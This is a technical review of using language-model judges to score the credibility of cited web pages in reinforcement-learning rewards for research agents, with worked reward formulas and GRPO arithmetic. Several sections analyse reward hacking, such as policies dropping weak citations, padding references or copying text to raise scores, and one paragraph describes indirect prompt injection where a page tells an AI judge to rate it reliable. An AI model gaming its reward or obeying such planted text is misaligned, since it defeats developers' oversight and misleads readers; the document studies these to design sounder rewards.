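# Using language models to rate the credibility of cited web pages in training rewards

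## What a credibility judge does during training

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer or report with citations. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, describe its work as a loop. The agent breaks a question into smaller queries, collects and filters the search results, keeps a working memory of its findings, and finally writes a response that attributes its statements to sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents, and several research groups have released open ones.

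Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task, from first search to final answer, is a rollout. Each rollout receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy attempts the same question several times, and each attempt is judged only against the others. If eight rollouts average 0.6, training makes the behaviour behind a 0.8 more likely and the behaviour behind a 0.5 less likely. The policy can't learn anything from a score that is the same for all eight. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a judge's score is constant across a group, the other parts of the reward alone decide the ranking.

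A program can score a quiz answer by comparing it with a key, but a long report has no key, so developers give the report and written criteria to another language model, the judge, and use its score in the reward. The judge does not have to be stronger than the model it scores. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open research agent of 8 billion parameters with two different judging set-ups. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models scored the rollouts and wrote the criteria, the agent gained an average of 5.7 points across four benchmarks in 1,000 training steps. It gained 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B, the model the agent had started from, in their place.

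A credibility judge rates only how trustworthy each cited page is.

### How DR Tulu scores citations

The main part of DR Tulu's reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each question. Three auxiliary terms cover format, searching and citations. The citation term uses the finished report and the text snippets the agent retrieved, each stored under its own ID.

1. The scoring code extracts the report's claims and lists the snippet IDs that each claim cites.
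2. The judge reads each claim next to its cited snippets and rates support: 1 for full, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. A claim that needed one gets 0, and a claim that did not gets 1.
3. The judge rates relevance: 1 if the snippets bear on the claim, 0 if they do not. Claims without citations get 1 automatically.
4. The code combines support *r* and relevance *p* into an F1 score, 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), which falls to zero as soon as either number is zero. It then averages F1 over all claims.
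5. A format term gives the share of cited IDs that exist in the store, which catches invented citations.

The result is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of valid IDs.

For example, a report might have ten claims and no invented IDs. If eight claims have full support, one has partial support (F1 of 0.67), and one lacks a citation it needed (F1 of 0), the average F1 is 0.87 and the reward is 0.92. The format term is easy to earn, since a report whose IDs all exist gets 0.4 even if none of the snippets support its claims.

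No term in the reward depends on whether a page is reliable. The publisher's name, the date and the site's record for accuracy play no part unless a snippet mentions them. Shao and colleagues did include an instruction to prefer authoritative sources in the prompt they gave GPT-5 to write example trajectories, which the agent imitated before reinforcement learning began. The policy may well have started with some preference for good sources, but the citation reward does nothing to preserve it. The rubrics for some questions could happen to require peer-reviewed evidence.

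The team switched off the citation term after step 650 of 4,000 because it had converged and its many judge calls slowed training. They switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 after citation quality had dropped. When they branched one run into versions with and without the term, overall performance was about the same.

### Two reports, one claim

Suppose two rollouts both state that high doses of magnesium from supplements can cause diarrhoea. One cites a national health agency, and the other cites a magnesium seller's blog that contains the same sentence. Each claim has full support from a relevant snippet with a valid ID, so each report gets a citation score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Because the scores are equal, the citation term does not lead GRPO to favour one rollout over the other.

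That does no harm for this claim, since the blog is right. But if the blog also says that magnesium cures insomnia, a report that repeats the sentence and cites the blog still scores 1, the same as a report that cites the agency for a more careful claim. A credibility rating is meant to separate the two reports. If the judge gives the agency's page 0.9 and the blog 0.2, and the ratings count towards the reward, the policy gets a higher reward for finding and citing the agency's page.

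*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) opens with nearly the same example, a medical question that one model answers from a government health agency and another from a personal wellness blog. The study then measures how often such problems occur in 761,495 citations from ten models with search. A judge scored whether each citing sentence was faithful to its source and, separately, whether the type of source suited the subject, so a blog could be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. The judge rated 30.6% of citations unfaithful and 27.1% unsuitable. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 drew only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in 12.3% and drew 30.1% from unsuitable sources. A reward based only on whether sources support the citing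 sentences would rank Haiku far above GPT-5 without penalizing Haiku's unsuitable sources.

These figures come from evaluation, not training. The suitability score depends on the type of publisher, so a sloppy official page passes while a careful doctor's blog does not.

### Support, authority, credibility and truth

That last point turns on a distinction that the literature often blurs. At least four different properties go under names like "credible" or "trustworthy".

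Citation support is a relation between a sentence and a page. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a clear test for it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*: a source *P* supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately do not judge whether *s* is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

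Authority is the standing of a publisher or author. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) treats it as a property that a source has before anyone reads the page, and measures it for websites by PageRank, a score that rises with links from other well-linked sites. The paper contrasts authority with credibility, which is a reader's own assessment of whether to trust something. Truth is a property of the page's claims and doesn't depend on who published them or what readers think.

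Any two of the four can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Support and authority | A report cites a health agency for a dose limit that appears nowhere on the agency's page. |
| Support and credibility | The seller's blog contains the report's claim word for word, but a reader who notices the order button distrusts it. |
| Support and truth | The blog states that magnesium cures insomnia, and the report repeats this accurately. |
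| Authority and credibility | A month-old site with a clinical layout and footnotes wins readers' trust, though hardly anyone links to it. |
| Authority and truth | An agency's page still carries advice that later trials overturned. |
| Credibility and truth | A retired pharmacist's ugly home page puts readers off and has its facts right. |

Developers want the rating to measure reliability, meaning how far one can depend on a page's claims to be true. Reliability is hard to observe, so ratings rely on a proxy. A judge that agrees perfectly with PageRank has learned which sites are prominent. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) used facts instead of links. It extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and counted a source as trustworthy if few of its facts were false, which produced estimates for 119 million pages. Both approaches produce a "trust" score,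 but the scores may disagree about the same page.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool of several agents with a generator of synthetic documents, and varied how trustworthy a document looked (its style, structure and web address) independently of whether its content was correct. When every document looked trustworthy and stayed on topic but was false, DR Tulu gave confident wrong answers in 59.1% of runs.

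A judge prompt's name is a poor guide to what it measures. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) includes a prompt for an "Information Sourcing and Credibility Evaluator" with two criteria: whether the agent understood what it retrieved and whether its output stays faithful to that material. Both criteria measure how well the sources support the output, so a report based entirely on a seller's blog could score ten out of ten.

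### What published rewards check

During training, a credibility judge mostly checks whether a cited source supports the claim. This practice goes back at least to GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained to answer questions with quotations from web pages. Human raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. The system used whatever pages Google returned, with no safeguard against untrustworthy sites. On a test set built around common misconceptions, the team found that the model could find support for false answers, and they concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Raters who happened to know that an answer was false were instructed to mark it unsupported,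 but an automated check that compares a claim only with its snippet lacks this safeguard.

Later rewards refine the same idea. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows DR Tulu's design, giving half of the total reward to the rubric and a fifth to citation quality. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds citation-aware rubrics to a reward for the correct final answer. *STAMP* (2026) gives extra credit to the search actions that first found the documents behind supported citations. This distributes reward more cleverly, but a search that finds the seller's blog gets the same credit.

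*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception. Its reward model follows a six-layer decision tree and stops at the first failure. Early layers check that a core claim has citations, that several sources support it, and that those sources are independent. The last layer applies only if the sources conflict, and checks whether the answer weighed their authority, recency and internal consistency. If the sources agree, the tree ends one layer earlier, at the same top label. A report can therefore get the top label by citing two supplement sellers who agree and have independent evidence, as long as it does not overstate their claims, without any check of the sellers' authority.

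Ratings of the sources themselves are far more common in evaluations of finished systems than in training. *SourceBench* (2026) scores cited pages, and *DREAM* (2026) scores cited domains. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) rates the sites that chat assistants cite using Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for factual reporting. Many evaluations, however, don't rate the sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks whether links work, whether pages are on topic and whether they support the claims. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses the same three criteria.

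One likely reason for the imbalance is that the judge can easily check support by comparing the claim with the snippet, while reliability depends on facts that neither text contains.

### The loop, and where it can go wrong

With a credibility judge in place, each training step runs like this:

1. The policy receives a question, searches, and reads some of the pages it finds.
2. It writes a report that cites a selection of them.
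3. The judge rates each cited page.
4. The ratings enter the reward together with the scores for support, format and the rest.
5. GRPO compares the rollouts for that question and updates the policy, which becomes more likely to cite the kind of page that earned high ratings.

The policy does not write the pages. It chooses among them, so whatever the judge overrates becomes what the policy goes looking for.

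Whether this improves the agent's sources depends partly on how well the judge's ratings agree with those of careful people, on accuracy as well as appearance. When Rousseau and colleagues asked annotators to check 50 of their synthetic documents, the annotators matched the intended label 96.4% of the time on whether a document looked trustworthy and 85.5% of the time on whether it was factually correct. People, too, find it easier to judge how trustworthy a page looks than whether it is true, so a judge could agree closely with them by rating only appearance.

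In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) class page design and a site's popularity as subjective signals, which may sway readers without reliably measuring quality. If a language model judge responds to the same signals, training will push the policy towards citing well-presented pages, some of which are sales material.

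A page's owner can also manipulate the judge by adding text addressed to it, such as a line telling any AI system to rate the page as highly reliable. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works if the model treats the text as an instruction. A support check carries some of the same risk, but a credibility rating is a more obvious target.

The hardest thing to predict is what the policy will learn from the reward. Citation rewards invite reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. Shao and colleagues give the example of a policy that copies retrieved text verbatim to raise its citation precision, and they use rubrics that change during training to penalise such habits. They also found that the models with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks, and suspect that policies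 adapt to the preferences of the particular judge used in training. The scale of training makes this worse. DR Tulu's run used 32 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and 4,000 steps, or about a million rollouts. In a run that long, the policy can start favouring a type of page that the judge wrongly accepts even if such pages don't turn up often.

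## Choosing what the judge rates and what it sees

Before training starts, developers decide what to ask a credibility judge, what to show it, and what scale it should use. These decisions heavily affect which pages the judge wrongly accepts. The evidence on them comes from tools for evaluating finished systems and from judges that rate related things, such as whole reports. None of the studies below used a page rating in a training reward.

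### Rating the page or rating the site

In *SourceBench*, the judge gives each cited page eight scores from 1 to 5. The right-hand column gives an assessment of how far a page's owner could earn the top score by changing the page's presentation but not its claims.

| Metric | What earns a 5 | Can presentation alone earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | A direct and complete answer to the user's query | No, but a false page can earn it |
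| Factual accuracy | Claims that cite primary sources (government, university, science) | Mostly, by adding references |
| Neutrality | A clinical tone, several viewpoints, no emotional language | Yes |
| Freshness | An update within roughly the past year | Yes, by changing the date |
| Author accountability | A named author with credentials and a linked biography | Mostly |
| Ownership | An address, a phone number, named leaders and funders | Mostly |
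| Domain authority | A government or university domain, a major news outlet or a long-established brand | No |
| Layout | No intrusive advertising, easy to skim | Yes |

The judge, a Qwen model, reads the full text of the page, because summaries and excerpts made its scores worse. It also gets metadata such as dates, but it has no search tool. The lack of search matters most for "factual accuracy", because the judge can give a false claim the lowest score only if it already knows the claim is false. Otherwise it has to judge by the references, so a false statement with links to medical journals can get a 5, while a true one with no links gets a 3.

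Some of the scoring rules are even cruder. Any .gov or .edu address automatically gets 5 for domain authority, so a student's personal page on a university site would too. The judge estimates advertising from extracted text, partly by looking for the word "ADVERTISEMENT". In the examples in its prompt, a PCMag laptop review and a Healthgrades article get only 2 for layout.

Suppose the magnesium seller redesigns the blog to name a doctor as author, show an address and phone number, cite journals, use a clinical tone and carry a recent date. The blog still states that magnesium cures insomnia. If the judge doesn't detect that this claim is false, it can give the page 5 on every metric except domain authority, where a small business gets 3. The overall score weights relevance, accuracy and neutrality 1.5 times as heavily as the other five metrics, so the blog gets 96 out of 100. The sources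 that GPT-5 cited had the highest average in the study, 89.

Even if the judge identifies the claim as false and gives the page 1 for factual accuracy, the total only falls to 83. The retired pharmacist's correct but undated and unreferenced page might get 5 for relevance, 4 for tone, author and layout, 3 for accuracy, freshness and domain, and 2 for ownership, for a total of 72. A page that the judge rated inaccurate can therefore beat a correct one, because the other seven metrics together outweigh accuracy, the one that matters.

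The eight scores also overlap. Author, ownership and domain scores tend to rise and fall together, so they partly measure the same thing. In the study, systems with higher factual accuracy scores gave more correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, while systems with higher author accountability scores gave fewer. But that comparison covers nine systems and uses source scores averaged over all kinds of query, so it's weak evidence about either metric.

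*DREAM* uses a much simpler measure. Its code reduces each link in a report to its root domain (an article on nature.com becomes "nature.com") and removes duplicates. A judge then gives each domain a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for its reputation, institutional backing and editorial standards. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's score is the average rating divided by ten.

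Redesigning the blog would not help the seller here, because the page is not part of the judge's input. The drawback is that every page on a site gets the same rating, so an agency page with overturned advice gets a 9 and the pharmacist's page gets perhaps a 3. None of the five validation experiments in the paper's main text tests this score, so its accuracy is an open question.

### Showing the judge a name or a page

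The two tools differ in whether the judge reads the page. Yao and colleagues tested both approaches, though for authority rather than reliability. They had five small open models rate the authority of 10,000 websites with known PageRank scores from 0 to 9. The models saw either the domain name alone or the name plus some text from the site. They rated the sites one at a time, in pairs, or in lists of ten with one site from each PageRank level.

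For pairs and lists, the models could either rank the sites directly or score each one, and scoring usually worked better. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the scores and PageRank, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | One at a time: name only | One at a time: with text | Pairs: name only | Pairs: with text | Lists: name only | Lists: with text |
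|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Adding page text hurt performance by far the most when the models rated sites in lists. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and Qwen3-8B from 0.67 to 0.29. When Qwen3-32B rated sites one at a time, its score barely changed, from 0.737 to 0.736. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long, unrelated texts in one prompt dilute the model's attention and make it rely more on surface features. That seems plausible, and it makes the result as much a reason for caution about long lists as about page text. Their abstract's claim that text consistently degrades judgment is stronger than their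 tables support.

The benchmark also can't show whether a credibility judge should read pages, because its labels are PageRank scores, which measure how prominent a site is regardless of what a page says. If a judge correctly lowers its rating for a badly sourced article on a famous site, the benchmark counts that as an error. Some of the labels are also strange. Spotify's site has a PageRank of 0 in the data, and the Xinjiang education department's site has a 2. Qwen3-32B gave the department's site a 9, which looks like the better answer.

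Text did help in two cases. The models overrated social media sites when given only their names, presumably because of brand recognition. Llama-3.1-8B rated 34 such sites 1.5 points too high on average, but not when it was given text. Text also helped Qwen3-32B compare sites of similar prominence. When it scored two sites as a pair and they differed by at most two PageRank points, it rated the more prominent one higher 36% of the time from names alone and 75% of the time with text.

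The 36% is odd because random guessing would get 50%. Tied scores could explain it, but four of the five models also scored below 50% when they had to pick A or B, so the size of that improvement is hard to trust.

Favoring prominent sites can still help a model answer correctly. In a separate test, the team collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web documents for each. Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly with all ten documents, and 77% when it first scored the documents' addresses for authority and kept only the top one. Keeping the most relevant document instead gave 52%. The authority filter beat the relevance filter for every model tested. The team had deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites and picked subjects where obscure sites often mislead, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary searches.

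For a training reward, rating pages one at a time has practical advantages. When the judge saw only site names, comparing pairs helped Qwen3-8B a great deal (0.71 against 0.42) but barely helped the two larger Qwen models, and ten sites took about 35 comparisons even with a shortcut that skips some pairs. Rating a list takes only one call, but a score from a list or a pair depends on the other sites in the prompt, so the same page could get different ratings in two rollouts that cite it. A single-page score can be stored and reused. However, many pages end up with the same score, a weakness that Yao and colleagues also report.

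### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

A site's name and the cited page can both leave out the most important fact about the site, which is who runs it and why. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) is the classic study of how people find this out. In it, 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates thought aloud while evaluating live websites, and all of them could search the web freely.

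In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500. The College's article argued against programmes that single out any group of pupils as likely targets of bullying.

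Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often rated the two equally, and 60% of the students preferred the College. On a 0-to-2 scale of how well they understood the College's site, fact-checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16.

The difference came from what they did in the first minute. Fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds and searched for the organisation's name. Historians who left took an average of 88 seconds, and some never left. Wineburg and McGrew call the fact-checkers' method lateral reading, which means opening new tabs to see what others say about a site before reading it closely. One fact-checker left the page after eight seconds and read about the College elsewhere. He recognised the article's phrase about not singling out groups as a coded reference to gay pupils, among others, only when he came back to it.

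The people who stayed on the page read it carefully. They noticed the abstract, the doctor's name, the clean layout and the lack of advertising, and seven of the ten historians commented on the references. Similar features earn a 5 under *SourceBench*. A language model has one advantage over the students, since it may have learned about the College during training, but that won't help it rate a site that appeared last month.

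A second, harder task used minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, but neither site discloses this. All ten fact-checkers found the firm, after about three and a half minutes, but only six historians and 40% of the students did. A judge that reads only the page cannot identify the firm unless it already knows of the connection.

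The sample is small, and the researchers chose sites that hide or play down what they are, which is where lateral reading should help most. It might add little on an ordinary hospital page. Searching alone is also not enough. One historian searched for the site's name in a new tab without adding words like "funding", and got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

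### Judges that search

The DRAGUN track at TREC 2025, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, gave language models a similar task. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) describes the track and a system built for it. For each of 30 news articles, systems wrote ten questions that a careful reader should investigate and a report of up to 250 words on what the reader ought to know. Human assessors had first researched each article on the open web, sometimes for hours, and listed the questions that mattered, with short answers and a weight for importance. Systems scored well if they covered the assessors' questions.

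Zhang's system works in a loop:

1. The model reads the article and writes five search queries, for example about the publisher's reputation or a key claim.
2. A search program finds candidate passages, and the model keeps up to three for each query.
3. The model decides whether it has enough information. If it doesn't, it notes what is missing and writes five more queries, for at most five rounds.
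4. It writes the questions and the report, with citations.

With GPT-4.1, this system got the highest report score of 28 entries, but that was only 0.23 out of 1. Some of the shortfall comes from the set-up, because the reports had to be short and could draw only on web pages from before 2022, while the assessors had used the live web in 2025. The questions did not have these limits, yet the best entry for them, from Perplexity's Deep Research, scored only 0.35. The reports mostly left things out and seldom contradicted the assessors' answers.

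Zhang concludes that the main difficulty is now deciding what to ask, rather than finding documents. This suggests that developers of a credibility judge should fix the most important questions in advance: who owns the site, who pays for it, and what unconnected sources report about it. The track did not test whether systems can turn such research into a rating, because its organisers wanted to help readers decide for themselves.

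A judge that can search can also check the claim itself. The fact-checking part of *DREAM* extracts up to 30 claims from a report and looks for evidence for and against each one. It uses neutral search terms, because searching for a claim's own wording would tend to find pages that repeat it. To check a claim that inflation fell to 2%, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate. *DREAM* tested this method on 15 pairs of true and false claims, where every claim had a citation that supported it. As false claims replaced more of the true ones, a citation-support score stayed flat, while the fact-check score fell. *DREAM* checks the claims in a report, but a credibility judge could check the claims on a web page in the same way.

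Having the judge research every cited page from scratch would be expensive. Zhang reports about $0.50 and two minutes per article with GPT-4.1, or three minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip with the open model gpt-oss-120b. DR Tulu's training run had about a million rollouts. If each report cited ten pages, judging them all would cost about $5 million with GPT-4.1 or take half a million chip-hours with the open model. Batching requests or using a cheaper model would reduce this, but probably not enough for most research groups.

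Most of that work would be repetition, though, because rollouts for the same question cite many of the same sites, and a site's owner rarely changes during a training run. A developer could research each publisher once, store a short dossier, and show it to the judge whenever a page from that site is cited. Dossiers for a run that cited 20,000 sites would cost about $10,000. It is harder to save money on checking individual claims, since there are many more claims than publishers, but those results can be stored too.

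### How many grades

A finer scale gives the policy more to learn from, but only if the judge can use it consistently. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine experts and three language models grade 303 research reports against lists of criteria, such as whether an answer about a medical treatment mentions side effects. The graders marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". The study measured agreement by macro F1, which scores how well the judge matches the experts on each grade separately and then averages the scores.

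Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without adding discriminating power.

The result doesn't show that the middle grade, "partially satisfied", carries no information, although judges and experts do seem to differ most on it. To get two grades, the team merged it into "not satisfied". Merging can only remove disagreements, because two graders who agreed before still agree afterwards. It also raises the score expected from chance. If the grades were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two grades and 0.33 with three, so a good part of the gap comes from having fewer grades.

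Some gradation is also useful in a training reward because a judge that can only answer "reliable" or "unreliable" will give many rollouts equal scores, which GRPO can't learn from. There is little sign that a moderately fine scale hurts. When Yao and colleagues replaced ten authority levels with five, Qwen3-32B's correlation in pair scoring stayed at about 0.75.

A sensible compromise is to have the judge answer several yes/no questions and add up the answers, so that each decision is simple but the total still has several levels. The wording of the criteria also needs care. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-grade agreement by one to three points, while having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about twenty.

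### A specimen rubric

The rubric below follows from this evidence, but nobody has tested it. The judge receives the page, the claim the report takes from it, a stored dossier on the publisher, the results of a neutral search on the claim, and the text of one source the page cites. It answers the first five lines with yes or no, and "cannot tell" counts as no.

| Line in the rubric | Reason |
|---|---|
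| 1. Do sources unconnected to the publisher treat it as knowledgeable on this subject? (Yes: a health agency on drug doses. No: a supplement shop.) | The page can't answer this about itself. Asking about the subject avoids giving a famous site credit for everything it publishes. |
| 2. Is the publisher free of a financial or political stake in the claim? (No: a restaurant lobby on minimum wages.) | minimumwage.com looks like research until someone finds out who pays for it. |
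| 3. Do independent sources agree with the claim? | This catches a false page on a good site and gives credit to a correct page on an obscure one. |
| 4. Does the cited source contain the evidence that the page attributes to it? | Historians trusted references because they were there. Opening one is a better test than counting them. |
| 5. Is the claim still current, going by later findings and not by the date on the page? | Anyone can change a date. |
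| 6. Give no credit for layout, tone, logos, listed credentials or the number of references. | A seller can buy all of these. The instruction may not fully work, since a model can respond to style without mentioning it. |
| 7. If independent sources contradict the claim, the rating is 0. Otherwise it is the share of yes answers. | An average would let good marks elsewhere outvote a false claim. |

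On this rubric, the redesigned magnesium blog gets 0 if the search finds the evidence against its claim. The pharmacist's page gets 0.6 because, although it has no references and nobody has written about its author, its claim is correct and current, and the author has no stake in it. The health agency's page with overturned advice also gets 0, despite its web address. All three ratings depend heavily on line 3, which is the most expensive line to run and the least reliable for claims that only a handful of sites discuss.

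## Turning page ratings into a reward

The judge rates each page, but GRPO needs one reward per rollout, and a report may cite twenty pages. The formula for combining the ratings matters a lot, because a rollout can score higher in ways other than finding better sources.

### Combining the ratings

Suppose a report makes three claims, each citing one page that fully supports it, and the judge rates the pages 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Of three other rollouts for the same question, one keeps the third claim but drops its citation, another leaves the claim out, and another finds a supporting page that the judge rates 0.9. The table gives their scores under five formulas, calculated from these example ratings rather than measured in an experiment.

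| Formula | Keep the weak citation | Drop the citation, keep the claim | Delete the claim | Find a better page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over cited pages | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowest rating | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of pages rated 0.5 or more | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credibility × support, averaged over claims | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, × share of required points covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

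Under the first three formulas, removing the citation to the blog earns as much reward as replacing it with a better page, and is much easier. Removing it also hurts the reader, who still gets the blog's claim but can no longer see where it came from. The mean can also be raised by padding. Three extra citations to pages rated 0.9 lift the original report's score from 0.70 to 0.80 without improving the report.

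Taking the lowest rating stops that kind of padding but penalises long reports. If each citation has a 10% chance of getting a bad rating, a report with five citations has a 41% chance of at least one, and a report with twenty has an 88% chance. One mistake by the judge can also decide the whole score. A threshold is less sensitive to small errors, but it gives 0.51 and 0.95 the same score, which produces many ties.

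A geometric mean falls between the mean and the minimum, and gives 0.62 in the example. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a model for legal and other research, uses one to combine its rubric criteria so that high scores on some criteria don't easily make up for a low score on another. Its criteria are scored from 1 to 7, though. On a scale that includes 0, a single page rated 0 would make the whole report's score 0.

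The fourth formula scores each claim separately. It multiplies the cited page's rating by the support score, and gives 0 to a claim that needs a citation but has none. A weak citation now scores higher than a missing one, 0.70 to 0.60. Multiplying also prevents a model from earning credit by taking a claim from the blog and citing the health agency for it. The agency's page earns 0.9 for credibility but 0 for support, so the product is 0, while an equal-weight average would be 0.45. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) similarly multiplies the results of three tests to score a sentence, so failing any one test gives the sentence 0. The tests are whether the sentence is more than a copy of the source, whether it says something that a checker would not accept from the question alone, and whether the source supports it.

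If a claim cites several pages, the code should multiply credibility by support for each page before combining them. Otherwise a report could cite a blog that supports the claim and a credible agency page that doesn't, and score highly on both support and credibility. This requires a support score for each page, but DR Tulu's judge reads all of a claim's snippets together. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores both the joint support and the share of sources that support the claim individually, so its judge already produces most of what is needed.

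DR Tulu's code gives full marks to sentences that need no citation. If a credibility score did the same, adding three such sentences to the example would raise the example's score from 0.70 to 0.85. It is safer to leave them out of the average.

### Paying for coverage

With scoring by claim, a model can still raise its score by deleting a poorly sourced claim. Deleting the third claim brings the average back to 0.90, the same as finding a better source for it. The reward therefore needs a term for coverage, meaning how much of what the question requires is in the report.

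Some existing rewards have terms of this kind. *Thomson* includes a logarithmic term for questions about supplied documents, so each additional grounded claim adds less to the reward than the one before. This is meant to stop the policy from scoring well by grounding only one or two easy claims. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu and colleagues instead count valid citations, up to a maximum of six. That count adds at most 0.016 to the total reward, and a policy can raise it by citing more pages for the same claims.

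The last formula in the table multiplies the average rating by the share of required points that the report covers. The list of required points could come from the question's rubric, which is the same for every rollout. If a report drops one of three required claims and the other two average 0.90, its reward is 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60, so it can reach 0.90 only by finding a better source for the third. Deleting an unnecessary claim with a low rating still raises the reward, as it should. A report with three required claims at 0.9 and an unnecessary one at 0.2 gets 0.725, which rises to 0.90 without the unnecessary claim. The formula works only if the list is sound. If the list includes the false claim that magnesium cures insomnia, the reward favors keeping that claim.

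A credibility reward also needs a value for uncited claims. *Thomson* gives a claim 1.0 if its sources entail it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 if it is uncited, 0.05 if the cited source is irrelevant and 0 if the source contradicts it. If a credibility reward also gave 0.1 to uncited claims, a model could increase its reward by dropping citations to pages rated below 0.1. Giving uncited claims 0 removes this incentive, but it treats an honest uncited claim as harshly as one that its cited source contradicts.

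### Where credibility would fit

Dr.Credit's reward shows how much room there might be for such a score. Its weights are

reward = 0.70 × rubric + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × searching + 0.05 × length.

The citation part of the reward is 0.4 × the share of valid source IDs + 0.6 × support. Neither term depends on whether a page is reliable. Credibility would fit most naturally in the support score. Since the citation part has a weight of 0.15, credibility would then affect at most 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 of the total.

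In the three-claim example, replacing the page rated 0.3 with one rated 0.9 would add 0.018 to the reward. If the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, raising one of them by a single grade on its five-grade scale adds about the same amount, 0.0175. Deleting the claim that cites the 0.3 page would also add 0.018, but if that claim fully satisfied one of the ten criteria, the rubric part of the reward would fall by 0.07. With these weights, the rubric therefore already discourages deleting claims that meet its criteria. A separate coverage term matters more when credibility has a larger weight, or when the rubric covers only a little of what a good report would include.

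### Why a small weight gives little protection

It's tempting to give credibility a small weight in case the judge is unreliable. Under GRPO this helps less than one might expect, because of how the method turns rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage sets how hard training pushes towards it or away from it:

advantage = (rollout's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts tie on everything except credibility, where they score 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the last rollout gets an advantage of 0.15/0.087 = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If credibility has a weight of 0.05, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a factor of 20 and the advantages stay the same. Any positive weight gives this result. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, as *Dr.Credit* does, which changes the advantages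 to 1.5 and −0.5, but the weight still cancels. Many also add a small constant to the denominator, as in the *CorrGRPO* (2026) formula, but the constant matters only when the differences between rewards are tiny.

So if the judge gave that 0.9 to the redesigned magnesium blog, training would reinforce citing it exactly as strongly as if the fourth rollout had been the only one to do better on the rubric.

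Exact ties on every other term are probably uncommon, but near-ties have much the same effect. If the other terms add up to 0.800, 0.805, 0.795 and 0.800, and credibility has a weight of 0.05, the fourth rollout still gets the highest advantage, 1.34. If the other terms are ten times as spread out (0.80, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.80), its advantage falls to 0.21 and the second rollout leads with 1.33. A small weight therefore limits the effect of credibility when the rollouts clearly differ in quality, but it does little when they are about equally good, because the other terms are then too close together to offset a mistake by the judge.

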